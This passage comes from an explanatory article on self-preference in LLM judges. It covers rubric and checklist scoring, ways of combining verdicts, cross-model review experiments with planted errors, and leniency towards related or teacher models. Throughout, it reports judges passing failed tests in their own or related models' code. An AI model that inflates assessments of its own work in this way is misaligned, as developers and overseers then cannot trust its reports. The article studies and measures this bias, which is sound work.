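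Pairwise comparison produces no verdicts on single criteria, so the researchers needed a measure that works for all four formats. They converted each judge's results into rankings of two outputs for the same prompt. They then measured how often the judge let an output win or tie a comparison it should have lost. When comparing the formats, they used this rate instead of the false-pass rate to calculate the self-preference ratio.

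Pairwise comparison was clearly the most biased format. Scoring by criteria was about as biased as direct assessment. In single verdicts, scoring one criterion per call produced slightly more self-preference than scoring all the criteria at once.

Pombal and colleagues offer conjectures to explain both differences. Pairwise comparison puts the judge's own output next to a rival's, which may help the judge identify and favour its own. A single criterion gives the judge a narrow question, which may make a failure easier to explain away. If the second conjecture is right, splitting the review into separate criteria has a drawback that is missing from the halo argument.

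The experiment is a limited test of item-by-item scoring because IFEval has only about one and a half instructions per prompt (834 across 541 prompts). When a prompt has only one criterion, scoring criteria one at a time is nearly the same task as scoring them all at once. A list of twenty criteria could give a different result, because the critic's overall impression could influence many more verdicts.

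The other feature is that the direct assessment prompt told the judge to report the fraction of criteria met, such as "2/3". A judge has to consider the criteria one by one to produce that fraction, even if it writes down only the total. The result therefore suggests that writing out separate verdicts makes little difference when a judge already counts the criteria met. It doesn't show how item-by-item scoring compares with "rate this answer from 1 to 10", which leaves far more room for a general impression.

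When judges scored one criterion per call, between 88% and 98% of each judge's errors in favour of its own output turned a loss into a tie. The judge usually missed the one failed instruction that should have separated the two answers, and rarely ranked its own answer first when that answer was worse.

### Pairs of equal quality

Unlike IFEval's instructions, most requests to a chatbot have no known answer. Yang and colleagues developed a way to measure self-preference on such requests without human ratings. They had twenty models each answer the same 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. Two outside judges that had written none of the answers, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each one from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity.

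The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. On a question asking for a very easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.25 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 9.375. Both answers recommended tying a bag of vinegar around the showerhead, so a fair judge seems to have little reason to strongly prefer either.

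Each of the twenty models then judged pairs containing its own answer and an equally good one from another model. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted self-preference only if it chose its own answer both times. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat did so in 74.1% of its 1,311 pairs.

That figure needs a baseline. A judge that never changed its mind and had no favourites would choose a given answer about half the time. A judge that often picked whichever answer came first would have a lower rate, because its two verdicts would conflict. The researchers therefore had each model judge equally good pairs written by other models, with one answer in each pair designated beforehand as the target. LongCat chose the target in both orders 43.4% of the time. Its bias is the difference between the two rates:

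$$0.741-0.434=0.307$$

| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose the third-party target in both orders | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

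(Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

Eight of the twenty models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured the answers of others. The biases were large in both directions, but the average across all twenty models was only 0.017, so there was no general tendency towards self-preference on these questions.

A judge can show almost no bias simply because it has no stable preference to measure. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, almost never chose the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped. To screen out such judges, Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time, but ten of them still showed a bias of more than 0.08, six towards themselves and four towards others. The remaining three fell in between.

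The two DeepSeek models in the table belong to the same line, but their biases differ by a factor of nine, so a developer who has tested one version of a judge should also test the next. The direction of the bias can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was heavily biased against its own answers here, but it was more lenient towards its own code on LiveCodeBench.

The method has some weaknesses. The two outside judges disagreed with each other by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin that defines a tie. Averaging their scores reduces this noise. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality. The researchers had deliberately chosen close pairs, and the experts' groups matched the automatic labels in 79.8% of them. That is respectable, but it leaves about a fifth of the pairs with disputed labels.

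A bigger problem is that the baseline doesn't remove a judge's style preferences. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, and its own answers are longer in 74% of the equal pairs, it will choose its own answer 74% of the time. In pairs by other models, the target is the longer answer about half the time, so the baseline is 50%. The method then reports a bias of 0.24, even though the judge would have favoured the longer answer whichever model wrote it. Yang and colleagues say the subtraction eliminates preferences for length and style, but it can't do so when the judge's own answers have more of the favoured quality than other models' answers do. Having other judges compare the same pairs would help, because a preference they share is probably not self-preference.

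The results for individual task types are also unreliable. One table lists a bias of 0.86 on text generation for the Qwen3 model trained for long reasoning, while another lists 0.336. The overall figures and the published confidence intervals are safer to use.

### Five questions in place of one

Yang and colleagues then tested a remedy on four models that strongly favoured their own answers: LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. As they describe it, the judge chooses between answers A and B five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decides. An answer that is better only in style should lose the vote.

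The bias fell in all four models, by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, which would take it from 0.307 to about 0.09, so the other three must have improved far less, by between 10% and 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5%. Simply asking the judge to explain its reasoning first worked less well and sometimes raised the bias slightly.

The published prompts don't match the description in the text, so this may not be direct evidence for item-by-item scoring. According to the text, the baseline judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 10 on the five qualities. But the bias is defined by choices between two answers, and the baseline prompt in the appendix shows the judge two answers and requires a single letter in reply.

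The prompt for the remedy lists the five questions, then tells the judge to make a final decision "based on overall quality" and to output a single letter with no other text. A judge that follows this instruction never writes down five choices, so nobody can calculate a majority.

If the prompts are accurate, the experiment compared a short pairwise prompt with a longer one that reminds the judge of five qualities, so the reduction in bias would come from better instructions for an overall verdict. If the text is accurate, the researchers moved from separate scores to pairwise choices and from one total to five votes at the same time. Neither version isolates the effect of itemising. A cleaner test would use the same list of qualities in both conditions, ask for one letter in the first and five in the second, and have a program count the votes.

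The finding still has some practical value, because the bias fell and changing a prompt is easy. But a developer shouldn't expect a 31.5% reduction from splitting a review into items, especially with judges the experiment didn't test.

### Why more criteria do not average the bias away

Combining many small verdicts cancels out random errors but not self-preference, because self-preference errors tend to favour the same output. Scoring item by item is therefore not necessarily fairer than giving one verdict.

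Take an output that really fails a share $f$ of its criteria. The judge wrongly passes a share $p_{\text{own}}$ of those failures because the output is its own. If an unrelated model had written an equally good output, the judge would have passed a share $p_{\text{other}}$. The score is the share of criteria that the judge marks as met, so false passes add $f \times p_{\text{own}}$ to the score of the judge's own output and $f \times p_{\text{other}}$ to that of the other. The advantage from self-preference is the difference:

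$$\text{score inflation}=f\,(p_{\text{own}}-p_{\text{other}})$$

In this formula, the inflation does not depend on the number of criteria. If an output fails 20% of its criteria, and the judge wrongly passes 15% of failed criteria in its own work but 10% in other models' work, the inflation is 0.20 × 0.05, or one percentage point, whether the list has ten criteria or a thousand.

The random error behaves differently. If the false passes are independent of one another, the standard deviation that they add to the score is

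$$\sqrt{\frac{f\,p_{\text{own}}(1-p_{\text{own}})}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of criteria. In the example, this comes to 5.0 points with 10 criteria, 1.6 points with 100 and 0.5 points with 1,000. On the short list, the noise hides the one-point bias. On the long list, the score is much more precise but still one point too high. A benchmark with thousands of criteria can therefore report a narrow confidence interval around an inflated score.

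The figures that Pombal and colleagues publish for LiveCodeBench make it possible to estimate the inflation for real judges:

| Judge | Own tests really failed | False-pass rate, own code | False-pass rate, unrelated models | Ratio | Inflation in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.3% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.7% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 5.2 |
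| GPT-5 | 5.8% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.6% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −0.2 |

Self-preference adds more than three times as many points to Maverick's score as to GPT-5's, because Maverick fails many more tests. Maverick's wrong passes could add almost 29 points to its score, but only about 7 of those points come from self-preference. The rest come from leniency that Maverick also shows to unrelated models.

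The calculation assumes that the judge wrongly rejects met criteria equally often in its own work and in other work. If it does so less often in its own work, the inflation is larger. The effect could be large for a strong generator, because most of its criteria are met. With a failure rate of 6%, a two-point difference in wrongful rejections would add almost two points to the inflation. The estimates also assume that the unrelated models' failures are as easy to spot as the judge's own, which favors the self-preference explanation in GPT-5's case.

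Item-by-item scoring can reduce the inflation only if it narrows the gap between $p_{\text{own}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$. It should do so according to the halo argument, but it showed no clear advantage over direct assessment in the comparison of formats on IFEval. Adding more criteria of the same kind does not change the gap.

Separate verdicts do let a developer measure the gap by comparing each "met" with the facts. This is slow when the judge and the generator are both good. About 2% of the tests that GPT-5 would mark as passed in its own code are false passes, so a developer checking at random would need to examine around 40 to find one. Checking a sample of known failures is much faster, since GPT-5 marks 38% of them as passed.

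### Combining the verdicts

The judge's separate verdicts then have to be combined into a score or a decision. CheckEval, a 2024 method, uses the share of "yes" answers, according to Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*. RocketEval gives the items different weights before calculating a final score, as *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) explains. HealthBench, the medical benchmark, also uses weights and subtracts points for faults. Its judges don't see the weights, so they can't easily adjust a verdict to reach a particular total.

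To accept or reject an answer, a developer can also give some criteria a veto or require every criterion to pass. The rules can lead to very different results. Suppose the bill-splitting function fails "loses no money" and meets four other criteria. The example below compares the results when the judge scores every criterion correctly and when it wrongly passes that one.

| Rule | All verdicts correct | Judge wrongly passes "loses no money" |
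|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 80% | 100% |
| Weighted average ("loses no money" counts 6, the others 1 each) | 40% | 100% |
| Veto for "loses no money" | Reject | Accept |
| All must pass | Reject | Accept |

With a plain average and a pass mark of 75%, the function passes even though the judge made no mistakes. An average lets good documentation compensate for lost money, so even an unbiased judge can approve broken code.

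Weights and vetoes solve that problem, but they make one verdict far more important. A false pass on "loses no money" adds 20 points under the plain average and 60 under the weighted one. The inflation formula must then multiply each criterion's contribution by its share of the total weight. The criteria with the greatest weight should therefore be the ones a program can check.

Requiring an output to pass every criterion is the strictest rule, and it rejects a lot of good work. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an output meets, and its errors are independent, a faultless output with 10 criteria has a 26% chance of rejection. With 20 criteria, the chance is 46%. In a loop where the generator revises its work after each rejection, these mistaken rejections waste time and can lead the generator to change something that was already right.

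The strict rule makes it harder for work with several defects to get through, because the judge has to miss all of them. At GPT-5's false-pass rates on LiveCodeBench, code with one failed test would get through 38% of the time if GPT-5 wrote it and 1.9% of the time if an unrelated model did. With two failed tests and independent errors, these rates would fall to 14% and 0.04%, but the ratio between them would rise from about 20 to about 400. The errors are probably not independent, though. If GPT-5 misunderstands its own function, it may well misjudge both tests for the same reason, and the 14% would then be too low.

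A reasonable compromise is to fail any output that misses one of the few criteria it must meet to be usable, and to average the scores on the rest. The bill-splitting function could fail outright if it missed "loses no money" or "rejects impossible input", while "explains its rounding" could count towards the average.

A program should apply the rule, whatever it is. If the judge goes through the criteria and then makes its own final decision, a general impression can override the separate verdicts. This happened in the *RubricBench* case of the missing replacement code. The prompt that Yang and colleagues printed allows the same problem, since it ends with a request for a decision on overall quality.

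### What the checklist studies measured

Most research on checklists tests whether they make LLM judges agree better with people. TICK, another method from 2024, has a model write a list of yes-or-no questions for each instruction. Its prompt, which *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces, calls for precise questions that cover everything directly relevant, usually two to eight of them. Furuhashi and colleagues credit TICK with showing that such lists improve agreement with human ratings. TICK can also use the lists in a loop where a model writes a response, checks it and revises it. Self-preference could do harm in that loop, and better agreement with human ratings does not rule that out.

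Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether checklists are always worth using. GPT-4o wrote almost 23,000 checklist items in six ways, some with longer lists, some with more specific questions and some with TICK's prompt. Eight judges, from 7B models to GPT-4o, then evaluated responses with and without the lists. In one task, they chose the better response in pairs that humans had already judged. In the other, they rated single responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of three experts.

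Checklists generally helped in the pairwise task, where six of the eight judges were least accurate without one. No way of writing the checklists was best for every judge, though GPT-4o did best on both tasks with specific questions that contained the expected answer. For a calculus problem, for example, one question was whether the response had simplified the derivative to 4x + 5. A model supplies these expected answers and may get them wrong.

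The researchers also tried having each judge evaluate a response or pair ten times without a checklist, then using a checklist only if the verdicts varied too much. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type in the pairwise task, but in none of them in direct scoring.

Using the checklist only when a judge's verdicts vary saves effort, but it is poorly suited to catching self-preference. A judge that reliably favours its own wrong answer gives the same verdict each time, so it would never trigger the checklist. LongCat chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of the equal-quality pairs, and a developer would most want to question these stable preferences.

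The results for individual items were also mixed. Furuhashi and colleagues took the checklists that had moved the scores of one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, further from human scores, and removed the items one at a time. About 40% of the items had made agreement with the human scores worse, though usually only slightly.

The items may still have been sound. When the researchers read a sample of the harmful ones, they considered more than 85% usable, and many matched criteria that humans had written for the same tasks. The experts' ratings in the direct-scoring data were also not very consistent, with a correlation of only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones. A sound checklist can disagree with a noisy human score, so the study doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

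None of this work measured self-preference. In the direct-scoring task, the responses came from older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, and none of the eight judges had written any of them. Pombal and colleagues later described their study as the first of self-preference in rubric-based evaluation. The evidence that checklists improve judging is therefore much broader than the evidence that they reduce self-preference.

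A judge's agreement with humans can improve while its self-preference ratio rises. Suppose that a checklist lowers a judge's false-pass rate from 40% to 20% on its own outputs and from 30% to 10% on those of other models. Its verdicts will probably match human ones more often, because it makes far fewer mistakes. But the gap between the two rates is still 10 percentage points, so the score inflation is unchanged, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.3 to 2. The checklist is still useful to someone who wants the model to find its own bugs, but it doesn't reduce the judge's advantage on a leaderboard that ranks it against other models.

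### What separate verdicts miss

Item-by-item scoring can miss problems with how the parts of an output fit together. For example, a report can have an accurate summary, a sound analysis and a clear recommendation that the analysis doesn't support. Each part would pass its own criterion. Someone reading the whole report would probably notice the problem, but a judge that answers one narrow question at a time may not look for it.

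Developers can turn some of these qualities into criteria. "Does the recommendation follow from the analysis?" and "Do all the revenue figures agree?" both require the judge to compare different parts of the report. But somebody has to think of each question first, and it is hard to list in advance all the ways good parts can form a bad whole. A model can improve on the listed criteria without improving as a whole, as happened with the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a list.

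Scoring item by item can also count one problem several times. If the bill-splitting function loses a cent, it may fail "the shares add up", "the example in the documentation is correct" and "the total matches the receipt". A judge that excuses the bug in its own code may excuse it three times. A longer list is therefore not always more informative, and overlapping criteria distort the score more if the judge is biased on them.

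One solution is to keep an overall assessment but limit its effect. After giving the separate verdicts, the judge answers one more question, such as "is there any reason not to use this output that the list does not cover?" A "yes" sends the output to a person, while a "no" changes nothing. The judge's general impression can therefore add a concern but can't override a failure on a required criterion. A judge that favors its own outputs may still wrongly answer "no", in which case the result is the same as without the extra question.

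## Having a different model do the review

The third remedy is to have a different model, usually one from another developer, review the bill-splitting function. With better criteria and a separate verdict on each item, the model that wrote the function may still be the one deciding whether it passes.

The argument for using a different model is strong because it didn't write the function, so it has no work of its own to favour. It may also miss different errors. If the generator treats rounding each share to the nearest cent as the normal way to split a bill, it may approve that line every time, in any session and with any list of criteria. A model with different training may not do this, and may flag that the shares add up to $9.99.

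Programmers working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can already send their code to OpenAI's Codex for review through a plug-in released by OpenAI, as Song notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). The plug-in suggests that programmers want a second opinion, but it isn't evidence that a different model catches more bugs than a second review by the first model.

### Four changes at once

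Changing the reviewer usually changes four things. A generator that checks its work in the same chat can still see the whole conversation, including its own reasons for each choice, while an outside reviewer starts without it. The outside reviewer also may not see the original request. It has different weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. And it may be better or worse at finding mistakes.

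Only the change of weights requires a different model. A developer can remove the conversation by opening a new session with the generator (fresh-context review). Any reviewer can work with or without the request, and the same company may also offer a more capable reviewer. If GPT-5.4 finds more bugs in Claude's code than Claude does, a developer would want to know which of the four changes was responsible, because some of them cost nothing.

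### An experiment with planted errors

Song tried to separate these changes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model then inserted 150 known errors, five per piece, with one from each of five categories, including false facts, internal contradictions and missing functions.

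Each piece then received three reviews in each of ten conditions, for 900 sessions in total. Claude reviewed its own work in four conditions. In the other six, the reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or one of two Google Gemini 2.5 models, each working both with and without the original request. Every reviewer had to list the problems it found, and a program matched the lists against the planted errors.

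The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer reports):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A review that lists six problems, two of which match planted errors, has a precision of 33%. If the piece contains five planted errors, recall is 40% and the F1 score is 36%. A reviewer can't get a high score by listing every possible problem, because each one that doesn't match a planted error lowers precision.

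| Reviewer | Sees the conversation | Sees the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | No | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Yes | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
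| Claude, new session | No | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same session, asked again | Yes | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(The scores are averages over sessions, so the F1 column doesn't follow exactly from the other two. The table omits the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored no higher than Claude's fresh-context review.)

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead of 3.7 points over fresh-context self-review was not statistically significant. With only 30 pieces of work, the test could easily miss a real difference. The two kinds of review do seem to behave differently. Without the request, GPT-5.4 found about two of the five planted errors per piece and Claude found about 1.4, but a larger share of GPT-5.4's reports matched none of the planted errors.

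Claude in a new session and GPT-5.4 received the same prompt without the request, and GPT-5.4 scored 3.5 points higher. When both were given the request, the gap was 8.5 points. GPT-5.4's higher scores could come from its different weights or from greater ability, and these comparisons cannot separate the two.

A fresh context did not clearly help on its own. Claude's F1 score was 27.1% in the original conversation, 23.8% in a new session that included the request and 28.6% in a new session that left it out. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Claude's fresh-context score was 37.2% in the first run, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third. If the differences are real, they suggest that the small advantage of fresh-context review over same-session review came from hiding the request rather than from removing the conversation.

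An earlier preprint by Song reported a significant benefit from a fresh context, based on the first run alone. The benefit was no longer significant when the other usable runs were included. The clearest result about self-review is that asking Claude to look again in the same conversation was the only condition that scored significantly lower than fresh-context review.

### Two reviews by different models

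A second reviewer can also be useful without being better than the first, if it finds different errors. Song tested this by combining the findings of two reviews. In the first run, Claude's fresh-context review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of them, so together they found

$$56+64-35=85$$

errors, or 56.7%. Two fresh-context reviews by Claude found 64 between them, or 42.7%. The gain of 14 percentage points was significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0. That pairing was among the best available, but the pattern didn't depend on it. Across the three runs, one review of each kind found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and two by Claude found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

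A single review by GPT-5.4 found as many errors as two by Claude, so much of the gain could come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 are therefore a more informative baseline. On the 29 pieces for which every session succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and one review by each model found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points was not significant, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3.

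Claude and GPT-5.4 also found more of the same errors than expected by chance. If their findings had been independent, they would have had about 24 errors in common (56 × 64 / 150) and found 96 in total. They actually had 35 in common and found 85, probably because some errors are easy for any model to spot and others are hard.

Some evidence still suggests that different models notice different errors. Song measured overlap as the number of errors found by both reviews divided by the number found by either. On average, two fresh-context reviews by Claude overlapped by 52.2% and two by GPT-5.4 by 59.3%, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review overlapped by 46.1%. Claude's fresh-context and same-session reviews overlapped by 59.9%, which is no lower than the overlap between two of its fresh-context reviews. This suggests that which errors a review finds depends on the model but not on whether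 the review takes place in a new session. The comparison is only descriptive, because overlap also falls when reviewers find different numbers of errors.

### Code, documents and the original request

The average scores hide large differences between kinds of material:

| Reviewer | Code | Tutorials | Presentation scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, new session, no request | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
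| GPT-5.4 with the request | 37.2% | 42.1% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 without the request | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |

Self-review had the highest F1 score on code, but cross-model review scored much higher on tutorials, where all six cross-model conditions beat all four self-review conditions. Song suggests that Claude's understanding of programming patterns helps it review its own code, while a different model brings other expectations about what a document should contain. These explanations are guesses, and the code and tutorial results each cover only ten pieces of work.

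The result for code is also weaker evidence for self-review than it looks. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted bugs than Claude did (40.0% against 36.7%). It scored lower because a smaller share of its reports matched a planted bug (35.6% against 46.9%). The matching program counted every other report as a false alarm, including any that identified a real bug in Claude's original code. This result gives a programmer who cares most about missed bugs little reason to prefer self-review.

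A smaller test on news articles was consistent with the result for documents. The reviewers checked Claude's analysis of 12 articles that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had examined. Over three reviews, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of 43 known errors and Claude found 55.8%. Precision was low for every reviewer, between 12.7% and 15.5%, so about one in seven reports matched a known error.

Withholding the request may stop a reviewer from checking only the stated requirements, but it also prevents the reviewer from noticing that the work doesn't do what the user asked. For example, if the user wanted the host to pay any leftover cent, the reviewer wouldn't know that a function that charges the last guest is wrong.

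In Song's experiment, leaving out the request raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 2.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.0, and lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.2. Nobody has tested whether these differences are more than chance. Flash's gain falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. Although GPT-5.4's average barely changed, its score fell by 7.4 points on code and rose by 10.4 on presentation scripts. For code, it is sensible to show the reviewer the requirements but not the conversation in which the generator did the work. GPT-5.4 scored higher on code this way than it did without the request, though on only ten pieces of work.

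### False alarms from the reviewer's own ignorance

A different model lacks some of the information the generator has. Suppose the bill-splitting function uses a feature that a programming library added last month. If the reviewer's training data ended before then, it may report that the feature doesn't exist.

Song sorted the false alarms from cross-model reviews by keyword and attributed 187 of 1,995, or 9.4%, to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. Of these, 136 were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the percentages are approximate. GPT-5.4 had a lower share of these errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fits the idea that they come from missing knowledge.

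Reviewers also rated cross-model false alarms as more serious, labelling 54.7% of them major or critical, compared with 28.2% of the false alarms in self-reviews. The labels are therefore a poor guide to which reports a programmer can safely ignore. Asking the reviewer to look up the current documentation or demonstrate the bug with a failing test should catch many false alarms.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

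The study is a single-author preprint without formal peer review, and its records of self-review are incomplete. The 360 self-review sessions ran through Claude Code, which copied the findings into files without keeping the raw output. In one run of same-session review, 92% of the descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run, along with 14 failed cross-model sessions, and treats the remaining self-review records as unverified.

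The matching program could also credit a reviewer with finding an error just for reporting the right line number, and nobody audited its decisions. It compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-context reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files, because it ran inside a coding agent that could read files in its working directory, and no record remains of which directory that was. None of its findings mention those files, but this doesn't rule out access.

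The choice of errors may have put cross-model review at a disadvantage. Claude inserted the 150 errors deliberately, so they didn't come from its own misunderstandings. A different model should help most with sincere mistakes, because the model that made them may repeat the same misunderstanding when it reviews the work. Any sincere mistakes in the original pieces weren't on the list of errors, so finding one counted as a false alarm.

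Song also looked for this effect in published results from ReaLMistake, an older benchmark of errors in LLM responses. On 649 faulty responses, replacing one of two same-model reviews with a cross-model review raised the share detected by only 0.5 percentage points (interval −1.2 to 2.2). This neither confirms nor refutes the main result, because the reviewers were models from early 2024 and the two same-model reviews differed only in their prompts.

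A cleaner design would score the repaired work rather than the reviewer's comments. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each receive a program the other wrote and must return a final version, either the original or a corrected one. The reviewer can't run the code or see the hidden tests. This design avoids having to match comments to errors. Because each model reviews the other's work, a difference in ability should also help in one direction and hurt in the other. Song had only one generator, so could not make that comparison.

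### Self, family and stranger

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 openly available models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems ranging from school maths and Sudoku to science and general knowledge. The models answered the problems and then judged answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers compared how models judged their own answers, answers from models in the same family and answers from models in other families.

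Their main measure is the improvement a developer would get by asking the generator for new answers until the reviewer accepts one. If the developer can keep trying indefinitely, the final answer is correct as often as the reviewer's accepted answers are. The gain is therefore

$$\text{gain}=\text{share of accepted answers that are correct}-\text{share of all answers that are correct}$$

In an invented example, a generator gets 60 of 100 problems right. A reviewer accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so 73% of the 74 accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 percentage points over the generator's original 60%. A stricter reviewer that accepts the same 54 right answers but only 8 wrong ones raises the share to 87%, a gain of 27 points.

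Gains were largest when a model from a different family did the review and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. In the two Qwen lines that the researchers studied before and after reasoning training, the training made self-review less useful and cross-family review more useful.

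The researchers also found that the more a reviewer's own written solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. This held both within and across model families, which suggests that knowing who developed a reviewer gives only a rough idea of how independent it will be.

Part of the advantage of cross-family review may come from weaker generators having more room to improve. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points by reviewing itself, while a generator that is right half the time can gain up to 50. The averages for a strong reviewer include many weaker generators from other families, which probably also make more obvious mistakes. The averages therefore don't show which reviewer is best for a particular generator.

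Another possible reason for the weak results of self-review is that some models already check their answers while writing them, so they may have little to gain from checking again. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This earlier checking would make a second model more useful even if the first judged its own work without favouritism.

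Reviews helped most with maths and logic, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, anyone can confirm that a completed Sudoku follows the rules. But confirming an obscure fact requires knowledge of it, so changing the reviewer helps only if the new one has knowledge that the generator lacks.

### Relatives and descendants

Judges can be lenient towards their relatives as well as themselves. The family ratios that Pombal and colleagues report for LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, show how large this effect can be. GPT-5's family ratio is 11.91, which means that it was about twelve times as likely to pass a failed test in the code of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B as in the code of unrelated models. Multiplying the ratios by the rates for unrelated models gives approximate false-pass rates:

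| Judge | Own failures passed | Relative's failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 22% (GPT-oss-120B) | 1.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 30% (GPT-5) | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 38% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 27% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 17% |

Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-oss-120B as the reviewer of GPT-5's code would lower the share of failures that get through from 38% to only about 30%. The smaller model was even more lenient towards GPT-5 than towards itself. Haiku would let through more failures in Claude Sonnet 4.5's code than Sonnet would. A second model from the same company may therefore offer little protection.

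Each of these figures is based on only one related model, because the experiment included just two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Failures in GPT-5's code may also be hard for any judge to spot. The judges from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families had much smaller family ratios on this benchmark, between 0.94 and 1.41.

Models from different companies can also be related, because developers often train one model on the output of another. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its output. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, and another copy on answers by Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two copies' answers to the same questions.

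The leakage score measures how far each student's win rate rises above its average when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. If the same is true of Gemini's student, the leakage score is 20%. A score of 0 would mean that the choice of teacher as judge made no difference.

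The score fell as the relationship became more distant:

| Judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| That model had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| An older series from the same company, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The preference remained almost as strong after an extra generation of training. It also grew with the share of a judge's answers in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. It was weakest on maths questions and stronger on subjective ones, which is another reason to prefer criteria with definite answers.

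The effect isn't universal. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 instead of Gemini, the score was close to zero for both student models they tried. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But companies rarely disclose which models' output they trained on, so a developer who uses a small model from one company as the generator and a large model from another as the reviewer may have chosen a student and its teacher.

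### Different companies, similar mistakes

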